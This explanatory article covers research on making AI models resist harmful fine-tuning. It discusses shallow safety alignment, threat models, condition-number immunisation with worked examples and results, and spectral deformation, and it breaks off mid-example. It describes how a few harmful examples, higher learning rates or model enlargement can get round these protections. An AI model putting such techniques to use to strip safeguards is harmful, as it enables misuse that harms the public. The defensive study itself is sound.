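# Regularisers that make models resistant to harmful fine-tuning

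## How fine-tuning removes safeguards, and what a regulariser can change

Harmful fine-tuning is further training of a released or hosted AI model on harmful examples, which weakens or removes the model's safeguards. In a language model, those safeguards are mostly learned refusals. A developer first trains the model to predict a very large body of text, then trains it to refuse harmful requests and behave safely in other ways, a stage called alignment. The refusals are stored in the same numerical weights as everything else the model has learned, so anyone who can train those weights further can overwrite them.

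A regulariser is a term that a developer adds to a training loss to give the model some property besides fitting the data. Since about 2022, researchers have looked for regularisers, and closely related transformations of the weights, that make a model resist harmful fine-tuning. They want later training on harmful data to progress very slowly, stop progressing, or ruin the model's general abilities along with its refusals. Many of them use the term immunisation for making a model hard to fine-tune on a harmful task while keeping it useful and trainable on others.

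### Why a few steps are enough

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through the company's public interface. This cost less than $0.20, and the resulting model complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat lost most of its safeguards after fine-tuning on 100 or fewer harmful examples, although developers use thousands or millions of data points for safety tuning. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a common set of harmless general instructions, also weakened refusals in both models, though to a lesser extent.

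*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from some of the same researchers, explains much of the speed. It compared aligned models with their unaligned base versions one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). On harmful answers, the two versions differ mainly over the first few tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions. Forcing the unaligned base model to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. Alignment training can therefore reach a good safety score while changing little besides the opening words.

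Harmful fine-tuning has to undo only a small change to remove a model's safeguards. When Qi and colleagues trained the aligned Llama model on 100 harmful examples, the loss and gradient were much larger at the first few tokens of the answer than at later ones. The earliest updates therefore mostly affected those first tokens, where the model would normally refuse. The share of harmful instructions that the model obeyed rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

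They attribute the shallowness of alignment to how models are trained. People who write training examples don't start answering a dangerous question and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what would follow one. Later papers offer theoretical explanations. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) traces the shallowness to a training signal that weakens along the response, and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that, over a fixed number of gradient steps, alignment training leaves the model's behaviour late in the response close to the base model's.

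How far into a response safety training reaches depends partly on the training method. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged curriculum suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training at positions 20 to 100. The curriculum helped against an attack that supplies the model's opening words rather than fine-tuning the model. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) collects other explanations for why safeguards are fragile, which locate safety in a few internal directions or small circuits. These would also leave little for fine-tuning to undo.

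### Who controls the later training

How well a defence can work depends on who runs the fine-tuning. In a fine-tuning service, customers supply data and the provider trains and hosts the model. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), sets out the usual assumptions. The customer controls only the data, some of which is harmful. The provider chooses the algorithm and its settings, may filter the data, and can design defences using its own harmful examples, which must differ from the customer's. Some customers upload harmful examples deliberately, perhaps to cause the provider legal trouble over what its servers then produce. Huang, Hu and colleagues think it is more common that customers haven't checked their data. The damage is easy to miss. When Huang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into a sentiment-classification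 dataset, harmful answers rose with the share of harmful data, while accuracy on the customer's task barely changed.

An open-weight model's weights are public, so anyone who has a copy controls all later training of that copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists other controls the developer gives up: users can delete any external filter, and nobody can monitor use centrally or recall the model after release. OpenAI withdrew a faulty update of its hosted GPT-4o model in April 2025, but it has no way to withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written.

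Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, describe an asymmetry between defender and attacker. The defender acts once, before release. The attacker then sees the finished weights and chooses the data, objective, optimiser, learning rate and number of steps. Only protection already in the weights carries over, so this setting relies heavily on the alignment stage. A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself can also intervene during and after the run.

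Zloczower and colleagues also define the attacker's goal, which is to achieve both a low harmful loss and a low capability loss. The harmful loss is the model's average prediction loss on pairs of harmful requests and compliant responses. The capability loss is the same quantity on tasks that measure general ability, and it matters because a model that agrees to everything but writes gibberish is useless. A defence can succeed by keeping either loss high. The problem excludes attackers who can afford to train a comparable model from scratch, because they don't need the protected weights.

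### What governs the speed of training

Training lowers a loss by small steps. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and gradient descent moves the weights a little way against it:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ is the vector of weights after t steps, ∇L is the gradient of the loss L, and η is the learning rate, which scales each step. In harmful fine-tuning, L is the harmful loss and ∇L is the harmful gradient.

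The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes from point to point. Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions. At the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, the loss rises steeply in directions with large singular values and stays almost flat in directions with small ones. The condition number κ is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. The smoothness constant is an upper limit on how fast the gradient can change anywhere in the region, so it is at least as large as the Hessian's largest singular value.

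A loss with two variables shows how these fit together. Take

L(x, y) = ½(ax² + by²), with a larger than b and both positive.

The minimum is at zero, the curvatures along x and y are a and b, and κ = a/b. One step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηa and y by 1 − ηb. If the learning rate exceeds 2/a, the first factor drops below −1, so x overshoots by more each time and the run diverges. The standard safe choice is one over the largest curvature, η = 1/a, which takes x to zero in a single step and multiplies y by 1 − 1/κ per step. Because the steep direction limits the learning rate, progress along the shallow direction is slow when κ is large: cutting y a hundredfold takes about 44 steps when κ is 10, and about 4,603 when κ is 1,000.

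The same factor appears in a textbook result for any strongly convex loss (roughly, one shaped like a bowl with no flat floor). After t steps, the squared distance to the optimum is at most (1 − σmin/σmax)ᵗ times its starting value, where σmin and σmax are the Hessian's smallest and largest singular values. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) builds its method on this result. Raising the harmful loss's condition number, σmax/σmin, weakens the attacker's convergence guarantee.

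Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that a worse guarantee does not necessarily mean slower training. The formula gives an upper bound on the number of steps, and training may need fewer. In the two-variable example with κ at 10, the bound allows 88 steps when training takes 44. A more serious problem is that the loss can be close to its minimum while the parameters are still far from theirs. If the example starts at x = y = 1 with a = 1,000 and b = 1, the loss is 500.5, and a single step brings it below 0.5. The thousands of steps that follow remove only the last 0.1% of the loss. An attacker needs a harmful loss low enough for the model to comply, which may be well above the minimum. If the steep directions hold most of the harmful behaviour, a large condition number barely delays the attack.

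Nguyen and colleagues therefore add a second target, the size of the harmful gradient at the released weights. Where that gradient is small, the model sits on a plateau and one harmful step gains little. But an attacker can offset this with a higher learning rate. If both curvatures in the example are divided by 1,000, the gradient shrinks a thousandfold but the safe learning rate grows a thousandfold, so the step count doesn't change. For this reason, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) doubt in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that simple flattening can work. A plateau slows an attacker only if something else keeps the learning rate low, such as a steep direction elsewhere or a provider who fixes the rate.

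Rosati and colleagues consider three ways of slowing a training run in general. A defender could place the model in a bad local minimum, where every small step increases the loss, but such minima are rare in deep networks and hard to find, and noisy training escapes them. The defender could also move the weights far from any harmful optimum, but pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks. The remaining option is to increase the curvature of the loss, which forces a smaller learning rate. This slows training, but only to a limited extent. For smooth convex losses, the number of steps guaranteed to suffice under Nesterov's method, the best method that uses only gradients, grows with the square root of the smoothness constant, which bounds the curvature. A hundredfold increase in that constant therefore raises this number of steps tenfold.

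Language models are very different from the example. Their losses are not convex, and the Hessian of a model with eight billion weights has more than 10¹⁹ entries, which is too many to store. Methods that work on curvature therefore have to use a proxy for the Hessian, and much of the difference between them is in which proxy they use.

### What a protected model has to do

Resistance alone is easy to achieve, since a model with random weights has no useful capabilities for an attacker to exploit. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) lists conditions for a defence that amount to three requirements: the model must resist harmful fine-tuning, remain useful on harmless tasks, and stay trainable, meaning that people can still fine-tune it effectively for harmless purposes.

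The paper defines resistance relative to a threshold of harmfulness that the defender sets. Strong resistance means that no amount of harmful training takes the model over the threshold. Weak resistance means that crossing it takes more steps than the attacker can run. A method that only slows convergence can therefore provide only weak resistance, and its value depends on how many steps the attacker can run. Both kinds must hold for harmful examples the defender has never seen, because attackers use their own data. The paper also recommends that defenders try the attack most likely to defeat their particular method. For instance, if a guarantee assumes plain gradient steps, they should test it against Newton's method, which corrects each step for curvature and would converge in one step on the two-variable example at any condition number.

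Researchers treat trainability as optional more often than any other requirement, and this paper does so explicitly, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected. One reason to require it is that people adapt open models for all sorts of commercial and scientific work, and if a defence blocks that work, many of them will want to remove it for innocent reasons. Zheng and colleagues make trainability part of their definition. Compared with training on the raw inputs, their immunised model must have a much larger condition number on the harmful task and one that is no larger on the other task. It must also keep its accuracy.

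### Accidents and attackers

A defence that fails against a determined attacker may still be useful. Rosati and colleagues distinguish a safety regime, where the aim is to prevent accidental misuse and harden safeguards against weakening in ordinary use, from a security regime, where motivated people with some skill and budget try to break the safeguards.

Fine-tuning on a harmless task commonly damages safeguards by accident. Safety seems to depend on a small set of directions among a model's billions of weights, so an update for an unrelated task should almost entirely miss them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that the update does miss them at first, then drifts towards them. It assumes that alignment is concentrated in a few sharply curved directions, that the harmless task's gradient starts out nearly perpendicular to these, and that the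 curvature of the harmless loss bends the path towards them. Then the displacement along the sensitive directions grows at least with the square of training time. The damage grows with the square of the displacement, hence with the fourth power of time, so doubling a short run multiplies the damage by about sixteen. This fits how refusals seem to hold and then suddenly fail, but the result covers only early training, and its main form assumes a model that starts out perfectly aligned.

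A customer who fine-tunes on mathematics problems will not search for a learning rate that breaks the safeguards, so a defence that makes refusals several times more durable could be enough. The same improvement helps much less against an attacker. Casper and colleagues report that ordinary safety training fails within dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning, and that the best tamper resistance to survive outside testing lasts several hundred. They also report that even thousands of steps may take minutes of computing and cost tens of dollars. A hundredfold delay, like the one in the two-variable example, would turn Qi and colleagues' six steps into six hundred.

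### Where the idea came from

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed task blocking, which makes a released model so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an adversary would do better to start from scratch. A defender could increase the data or the computation an adversary needs, and their experiments dealt with data. They measured how far the model, after the best fine-tuning an adversary could find, outperformed a randomly initialised model given the same examples. A perfect block brings that advantage to zero or below.

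Henderson and colleagues' method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), has two nested loops. The inner loop simulates an adversary by fine-tuning the model on the harmful task for a few steps. The outer loop changes the starting weights so that the adversary ends up with a high loss, while preserving performance on a wanted task. They tested it on a small scale, using a tiny version of the language model BERT and short professional biographies with the pronouns neutralised. Identifying occupation was the task to keep, and identifying gender was the task to block. After fine-tuning, the blocked model identified gender about as well as a random one at every dataset size, even though the simulated adversary took only 16 steps and the real one up to 1,000. An older technique that removes gender information without simulating fine-tuning made no difference. They largely left to future work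 whether the blocked model could still be trained on other tasks.

*IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2023) applied the same two-loop structure to image generators and introduced the term "immunising" for protecting a model this way before release. Zheng and Yeh took copies of Stable Diffusion, each with one kind of object erased, and tried to reteach the object by fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added low-rank matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Averaged over ten objects, a classifier then recognised the erased object in 45.5% of images from the unprotected models and 2.2% from those protected with IMMA. Zheng and Yeh acknowledged that IMMA also did substantial damage to objects it was not meant to affect, for which accuracy fell from 70.6% to 49.3%.

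Methods for large language models followed from 2024, and by 2026 Zloczower and colleagues had sorted fifteen defences, including MLAC, into two families. Anchoring defences are meant to keep the harmful loss high however the attacker trains. Self-destruction defences allow the harmful loss to fall but are meant to make general capability collapse at the same time. Most of these methods came without an explanation of why fine-tuning should become hard, as did IMMA, whose designers judged it by the generated images. Zheng and Yeh returned to this question in 2025 with two colleagues and proposed an explanation based on the condition number of the harmful loss.

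## The condition-number regulariser

To make this explanation exact, Zheng and colleagues analysed a much simpler attack than the ones in the IMMA experiments. They split a model into a feature extractor, which turns each input into a list of numbers called features, and a linear classifier, which predicts from weighted sums of those features. The attacker keeps the released feature extractor unchanged and trains only a new classifier on harmful data. This kind of fine-tuning, called linear probing, is common and takes little compute. The defender can prepare for it only by changing the feature extractor.

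In the analysis the feature extractor is linear too, and multiplies each input by a square matrix θ. The attacker stacks the harmful inputs as the rows of a matrix X_H, collects the values to predict in Y_H, and looks for classifier weights w that minimise the squared error

L_H(w) = ‖X_H θ w − Y_H‖²

The model also has a primary task, the harmless one that its developer trains it for, with inputs X_P and targets Y_P.

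### The definition of an immunised model

Differentiating the squared error twice with respect to w gives the Hessian of the harmful probe:

H_H(θ) = θᵀK_Hθ, where K_H = X_HᵀX_H

This leaves out a factor of two, which cancels in the condition number. Zheng and colleagues call K_H the covariance matrix of the harmful inputs. Its singular values are large in directions where the inputs vary a lot and small where they vary little. The matrix θ rescales these directions before the features reach the classifier, so by choosing θ, a defender also chooses the curvature the attacker will face. The primary task has a Hessian of the same form, H_P(θ) = θᵀK_Pθ.

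Let κ_H(θ) and κ_P(θ) be the condition numbers of the two Hessians, and let I be the identity matrix, which stands for having no feature extractor at all. A model counts as immunised if it meets three conditions:

- κ_H(θ) is much larger than κ_H(I), so the harmful task is harder to learn from the features than from the raw inputs.
- κ_P(θ) is no larger than κ_P(I), so the primary task is no harder to learn.
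- With θ in place, the best classifier for the primary task does about as well as it would with any other feature extractor.

The definition gives no threshold for "much larger". In a linear model, the third condition holds whenever θ is invertible, because the classifier can undo θ. If w* is the best classifier on the raw inputs, then θ⁻¹w* makes the same predictions from the features. The attacker's classifier can undo θ in the same way, so the lowest harmful loss stays the same. Only the number of gradient steps needed to approach it changes, which is weak resistance at best.

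The Hessian depends on the harmful inputs but not on Y_H, so a defender needs examples of harmful inputs but no harmful answers. However, two tasks with the same inputs also have the same condition number, whatever the classifier has to predict, so the method cannot distinguish them. For example, a linear probe learning to refuse a set of requests would have the same Hessian as one learning to comply with them.

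### A worked example

Suppose each input has two components. The harmful inputs vary mostly in the first and the primary inputs mostly in the second:

K_H = diag(4, 1), K_P = diag(1, 4)

Without a feature extractor, both condition numbers are 4. Now let θ = diag(2, 1), which doubles the first component. Because θ appears twice in the Hessian, the first entry of each matrix quadruples:

H_H = diag(16, 1), H_P = diag(4, 4)

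The harmful task's condition number rises from 4 to 16, and the primary task's falls from 4 to 1. With a learning rate of one over the largest curvature, the attacker needs about 71 steps instead of 16 to cut the slowest-shrinking error a hundredfold. Someone training a probe for the primary task needs one step instead of 16.

Zheng and colleagues summarise such changes in a relative immunisation ratio, which divides the change in the harmful condition number by the change in the primary one:

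[κ_H(θ)/κ_H(I)] ÷ [κ_P(θ)/κ_P(I)] = (16/4) ÷ (1/4) = 16

A high ratio does not guarantee that a model meets the definition, so both condition numbers need to be considered separately. If θ stretches the first component by 4 instead of 2, the harmful condition number becomes 64, the primary one returns to 4, and the ratio is still 16. If θ stretches it by 100, the condition numbers are 40,000 and 2,500, and the ratio is again 16, although the primary task has become far harder than it was on the raw inputs.

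### When selective protection is possible

The ratio stops at 16 in the example because of the data. For any direction v in the input space, compare how much the harmful inputs vary along it, vᵀK_Hv, with how much the primary inputs do, vᵀK_Pv. Let M be the largest value of the first divided by the second, over all directions, and m the smallest. Then every invertible θ satisfies

κ_H(θ) ≤ (M/m) κ_P(θ)

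because the harmful Hessian's largest singular value is at most M times the primary one's largest, and its smallest is at least m times the primary one's smallest. In the example the quotient is 4 along the first component and ¼ along the second, so M/m is 16. A feature extractor reaches this limit if it makes the primary features vary equally in all directions, which is what diag(2, 1) does.

If the two covariance matrices are identical or differ only by a scale factor, the quotient is the same in every direction and M/m is 1. The two condition numbers are then equal for every θ, so selective protection is impossible because anything that slows the attacker slows the legitimate user just as much. For example, if K_H and K_P are both diag(4, 1), the extractor diag(2, 1) raises both condition numbers to 16.

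Zheng and colleagues instead say that protection depends on the angles between the principal directions of the two covariance matrices, and that it fails if these directions, sorted by size, line up perfectly. This is too strong. The directions of K_H = diag(2, 1) and K_P = diag(100, 1) line up in this way, yet the extractor diag(0.1, 1) raises the harmful condition number from 2 to 50 and lowers the primary one from 100 to 1. Their statement relies on a formula that expresses the Hessian's singular values through these angles, and that formula is exact only when the principal directions of θ line up with those of the data. Only proportional covariances rule out selective protection, but the closer the two covariances are to proportional, the less selective the protection can be.

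### The two regularisers

A defender could try to train θ on the condition numbers directly, but a condition number can jump and is not differentiable everywhere, which makes it awkward for gradient descent. Nenov, Haider and Balazs (2024), in *(Almost) Smooth Sailing*, had already built a smoother substitute for lowering one. They wanted to make the layers of a neural network numerically stable, and tried it on classifying and cleaning up noisy images of digits. For a matrix S with singular values σᵢ, it is

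R_well(S) = ½ (σ_max² − mean of σᵢ²)

This is zero only when all the singular values are equal, which means a condition number of 1. Zheng and colleagues apply it to the primary Hessian. For the harmful Hessian they designed a counterpart that pushes the condition number up:

R_ill(S) = 1 / [½ (mean of σᵢ² − σ_min²)]

Here the mean covers only the non-zero singular values. R_ill shrinks towards zero as the smallest singular value falls further below the rest. In the worked example, R_well of the primary Hessian drops from 3.75 to 0, and R_ill of the harmful Hessian drops from 0.27 to 0.016.

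Both quantities depend on the size of the singular values as well as their ratios. Doubling θ multiplies a Hessian by four and divides its R_ill by sixteen, but leaves the condition number unchanged. The theorem linking R_ill to the condition number, 1/log κ ≤ σ_max² R_ill, is therefore informative only while the largest singular value stays moderate.

The full training objective adds the two regularisers to the ordinary loss on the primary task, L_P, whose classifier has weights ω:

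minimise over ω and θ: λ_H R_ill(H_H(θ)) + λ_P R_well(H_P(θ)) + L_P(ω, θ)

Each term promotes one condition of the definition, and the constants λ_H and λ_P set the balance among the terms. The algorithm computes K_H and K_P once, then repeats three steps. It updates ω by a gradient step on the primary loss, computes both Hessians from the current θ, and updates θ using the gradients of all three terms. Before updating θ, it multiplies the gradient of R_ill by the inverse of K_H and that of R_well by the inverse of K_P. The whole update needs only one backward pass through the model, whereas IMMA had to differentiate through a simulated attack.

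### What the guarantees cover

The inverse covariances make it possible to prove that each regulariser moves its condition number in the right direction. Let H_H have k non-zero singular values, the smallest being σ_k with direction v_k. The gradient of R_ill with respect to θ is then proportional to

K_Hθ(σ_k v_k v_kᵀ − H_H/k)

Multiplying by the inverse of K_H removes the leading K_H. The remaining update keeps the Hessian's principal directions in place and changes each singular value separately:

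σᵢ becomes σᵢ(1 + cσᵢ/k)² for every singular value except the smallest

σ_k becomes σ_k(1 − c(1 − 1/k)σ_k)²

where c is positive and grows with the step size. If the smallest singular value is unique and the step is small enough, that value shrinks while all the others grow, so the condition number rises at every step. With c = 0.1, one step takes the harmful Hessian of the example from diag(4, 1) to about diag(5.8, 0.9), and its condition number from 4 to 6.4. The corresponding proof for R_well has the largest singular value shrinking and the others growing, so the primary condition number falls.

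These proofs cover each regulariser acting alone, but all three terms of the objective change the same θ, so they can conflict. For example, if K_H and K_P are both diag(4, 1), a step on R_ill stretches the first component and shrinks the second, while a step on R_well does the reverse. If the two steps are the same size, they cancel and neither condition number changes. The gradient of the primary loss may move θ in yet another direction.

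Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees may not all hold in joint training, and they rely on a suitable choice of λ_H and λ_P. They set these by balancing the sizes of the two regularisers' gradients and then searching nearby values. In the deep-network experiments λ_H ended up at least ten billion times as large as λ_P, which suggests how differently the two terms scale. The proofs also assume plain gradient steps, whereas the experiments used Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, on the digit images and momentum on the deep networks. The theorems explain why the method might work, but their guarantees don't extend to the trained models.

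### Results on linear models

The experiments use harmless tasks as stand-ins for harmful ones. In the first, Zheng and colleagues divided a public dataset of house sales by zoning category. The "harmful" task was predicting sale prices in the low-density residential zone, and the primary task was predicting lot sizes in the other zones. Each house had 79 input features. In the second, they made ten binary classification tasks from the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST and tried all 90 ways of choosing one task as harmful and another as primary.

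They compared the method with three baselines: minimising R_ill alone, IMMA, and using gradient descent to directly minimise the primary condition number minus the harmful one. The table gives the factor by which each method multiplied the two condition numbers relative to the raw inputs. The MNIST figures are averages over all pairs, so the average ratio differs from the quotient of the other two columns.

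| Method | House prices: harmful | House prices: primary | House prices: ratio | MNIST: harmful | MNIST: primary | MNIST: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R_ill alone | 90.0 | 72.4 | 1.2 | 14.8 | 8.7 | 1.9 |
| IMMA | 7.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Direct optimisation | 1.5 | 0.016 | 93 | 3.2 | 0.76 | 70 |
| Full method | 18.9 | 0.053 | 356 | 6.3 | 0.15 | 70 |

R_ill alone worsened the conditioning of the harmful house-price task far more than any other method, but it worsened the primary task's conditioning nearly as much. IMMA had the same problem on a smaller scale. The full method's ratio of 356 combines a 19-fold rise in the harmful condition number with a 19-fold fall in the primary one, so half of the effect, on a logarithmic scale, comes from making the primary task easier. Direct optimisation's ratio of 93 comes mostly from the primary task, since the harmful condition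 number rose by only 50%.

On MNIST, the full method and direct optimisation had the same average ratio, about 70, but direct optimisation was much less reliable. Its ratio had a standard deviation of 54, compared with 3 for the full method, and it failed on 32 of the 90 pairs. The full method succeeded on all 90, IMMA on one, and R_ill alone on none.

Zheng and colleagues also ran the house-price attack itself, using gradient descent with an exact line search, which picks the step size that lowers the loss most at each step. Compared with training on the raw inputs, the classifier's weights approached their optimum more slowly on the harmful task and faster on the primary task, which agrees with the theory. But Zheng and colleagues measured the weights' distance from their optimum, not the loss, so the results don't show how long the price predictions stayed poor.

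### Results on deep networks

Real feature extractors are not linear, so Zheng and colleagues then tested two image classifiers already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ResNet18 is a small convolutional network and ViT is a transformer. The primary task was ImageNet classification. The harmful task was to identify either the model of a car (Stanford Cars) or the country where a photograph was taken (Country211). They retrained only the last two convolutional blocks of ResNet18 and the last block of ViT. The next table compares each immunised network with the original network rather than with raw inputs.

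| Network and harmful task | Harmful condition number | Primary condition number | Ratio | Ratio for direct optimisation | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Cars | × 2.4 | × 0.70 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 68.24% → 62.36% |
| ResNet18, Country211 | × 3.3 | × 0.40 | 8.7 | 1.5 | 68.24% → 65.01% |
| ViT, Cars | × 7.9 | × 0.32 | 34.5 | 26.4 | 81.78% → 82.79% |
| ViT, Country211 | × 20.9 | × 0.70 | 41.3 | 16.5 | 81.78% → 83.17% |

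In all four cases, the method beat every baseline on the ratio, and IMMA's ratio was below 1. When the researchers trained probes on Stanford Cars, accuracy rose most slowly on the networks immunised with the full method.

ResNet18 gained modest protection but lost almost six points of ImageNet accuracy when Cars was the harmful task. Such a loss is possible because, with a non-linear extractor, a new classifier is not guaranteed to be able to undo the extractor's changes. The regulariser may not be the main cause, though. IMMA hardly changed either condition number in that test and still lost 4.7 points, which suggests that retraining the last blocks caused much of the loss. ViT's gain in accuracy may likewise come from the extra training on ImageNet, since five of the six baseline runs on ViT also improved its accuracy.

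Zheng and colleagues estimated the condition numbers for the deep networks. To save memory, they averaged the values from 20 random groups of 100 images each. ResNet18 produces 512 features per image, but 100 images can vary in at most 100 directions of that space. Each estimate therefore leaves out most of the Hessian's directions, and the weakest of those determine the true condition number.

### How much depends on the attacker's method

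The theory is exact for an attacker who trains a linear probe on linear features, with squared error and gradient descent. Such an attacker has no need of gradient descent. The best classifier has a formula,

w* = (θᵀK_Hθ)⁻¹θᵀX_HᵀY_H

and a computer can find it by solving one system of linear equations. There are no gradient steps for a large condition number to multiply. On the house-price data the system has 79 unknowns. Poor conditioning does make a direct solution less precise, by roughly one decimal digit for every tenfold increase in the condition number, but standard double-precision arithmetic carries about sixteen digits. A 19-fold increase costs little more than one of them. The immunisation algorithm itself solves regularised least-squares systems of this kind when it applies the inverse covariances.

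A classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for image labels, has no such formula, and its training does take repeated steps. The amount of protection still depends on the optimiser. Li, Wang and colleagues tested the regulariser independently on ResNet18 with four harmful datasets in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026). Immunisation reduced the probe's accuracy, averaged over training, by 5% to 36% relative to the unprotected network, but by only 1% to 15% when they trained the probe with a different standard optimiser.

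Linear probing is also a large restriction. As long as the feature extractor stays fixed and the loss is squared error, the Hessian is the same at every step, so the defender's condition number lasts for the whole attack. Someone who holds the weights can also train the feature extractor, which changes the features and the curvature, so the defender's condition number describes only the starting point. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning*, which proposes a later method, likewise objects that nothing guarantees the protection from condition-number regularisers will persist. Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, add that real fine-tuning runs for thousands of updates, enough to overcome defences that shape only the local geometry of the loss.

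In their conference talk, Zheng and colleagues called the work a first step towards a principled understanding of immunisation. They did not test it on language models, but Nguyen and colleagues later extended the approach to them. For a linear probe on ResNet18, the matrix to condition is only 512 by 512. A language model's Hessian is far too large to condition directly, so a defender needs a proxy, such as the singular values of individual weight matrices.

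## Spectral deformation and its proved limit

Rosati and colleagues use this proxy in spectral deformation (SpecDef), a method that multiplies a few singular values in a few weight matrices by thousands or millions and adds compensating matrices to keep the model's outputs the same. The curvature during fine-tuning is then much higher, so learning rates that suited the original model ruin the protected one within a few steps. Their February 2026 paper also proves that such methods have a limit, because an attacker who knows about the inflated singular values can bring them back down by making the model several times larger.

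SpecDef is a one-off transformation of a trained model's weights, not a regulariser. It adds no loss term and needs no training or harmful data. Transforming ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, takes less than 15 seconds.

### Why curvature

A standard formula shows what a defender can work on. If gradient descent starts at distance D from a solution, and the loss has smoothness constant L, then

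(LD/ε)² steps

are enough to bring the size of the gradient down to ε. The attacker chooses ε, which leaves L and D. Rosati and colleagues expect little from D, because pretrained weights already lie close to most solutions and methods that tried to increase the distance have failed. Their own experiments point the same way, since SpecDef worked about as well on a Llama model that still had its hazardous knowledge as on one that had lost it. Besides bad local minima, they also reject making the gradients noisy, because earlier work on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a classifier) had defeated that kind of defence.

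L is more promising because a defender can raise it almost without limit. A larger L only weakens the attacker's guarantee, but steeper curvature also makes plain gradient descent diverge at a lower learning rate.

### From one weight matrix to the Hessian

A defender can raise the Hessian's largest singular value without computing the whole Hessian. The Hessian consists of blocks, one for each pair of weight matrices, and its largest singular value is at least as large as that of any block, so it is enough to make one block's largest singular value large.

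Consider a network with three layers of one weight each and no activation functions, f(x) = θ₃θ₂θ₁x. The second derivative of f with respect to θ₁ and θ₃ is θ₂x, so multiplying θ₂ by 1,000 multiplies this entry of the Hessian by 1,000. In a larger network, the corresponding block is a product of matrices ABC. Here B is the weight matrix of a layer in between, while A and C depend on the data, the activation functions and sometimes other layers. Rosati and colleagues prove that

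σ₁(H) ≥ σᵣ(A) · σ₁(B) · σₛ(C) · cos φ₁ · cos φ₂

where σ₁ is a matrix's largest singular value, σᵣ its r-th largest, and H the Hessian. The angles φ₁ and φ₂ measure how well the directions that the matrices stretch line up with one another. The inequality holds for every r and s, so a defender can use whichever pair gives the highest bound. With the angles fixed, the bound grows in proportion to σ₁(B). If the directions are perpendicular, a cosine is zero and the bound is useless.

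Rosati and colleagues checked the bound on networks only four units wide, where they could compute the full Hessian. In a three-layer network, raising the chosen singular value from 1 to 5,000 increased the Hessian's largest singular value from 1.5 to about 3,500, averaged over 30 random starts. In a self-attention layer, the main component of a transformer, the same change increased the Hessian's largest singular value from 2.5 to about 7,600. The bound always held but was loose, averaging about 1,500 for the three-layer network and 1,600 for the self-attention layer at the highest setting.

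The theorem has a gap in the step from the network's output to the loss. It bounds the curvature of the output, but the Hessian of the loss also contains a Gauss–Newton term, which comes from products of the output's first derivatives. The proof neglects this term by assuming that the model is still far from a minimum of the harmful loss. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that the term can partly offset the inflated curvature near a minimum. The assumption is in some tension with their argument that pretrained weights lie close to good solutions, although a model can have a high loss even when its weights are close to a good solution.

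### How the outputs stay the same

The singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as θ = UΣVᵀ, where Σ lists the singular values on its diagonal and U and V contain the directions that go with them. SpecDef multiplies the k largest singular values by a factor α, which turns Σ into Σ̃. It then replaces θ with two matrices:

θ′ = UΣ̃Vᵀ

θ_comp = UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ

Their product θ_comp θ′ is UΣVᵀ, the original matrix. For example, if θ = diag(3, 1), k = 1 and α = 1,000, the model first multiplies by diag(3,000, 1) and then by diag(0.001, 1).

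The compensating matrix becomes a new layer immediately after the inflated one, with no activation function in between. In some networks an existing layer could absorb the compensation instead, but this requires activation functions whose output doubles when their input doubles, and likewise for other changes of scale. Most modern language models don't have them.

In most of the language-model experiments, Rosati and colleagues inflated the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. When they protected a single matrix with α = 10,000, the share of harmful answers stayed at or below 6% for the value and output matrices of the attention layers at all three depths they tried, but was 56% for an "up" matrix (which widens the representation inside a layer) in the middle of the model. They suggest that the bound is loose for the less effective matrices because these are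 often rank-deficient, meaning that some of their singular values are zero or nearly zero.

### A worked example

Consider a model with two weights whose output ab should be 2:

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 2)²

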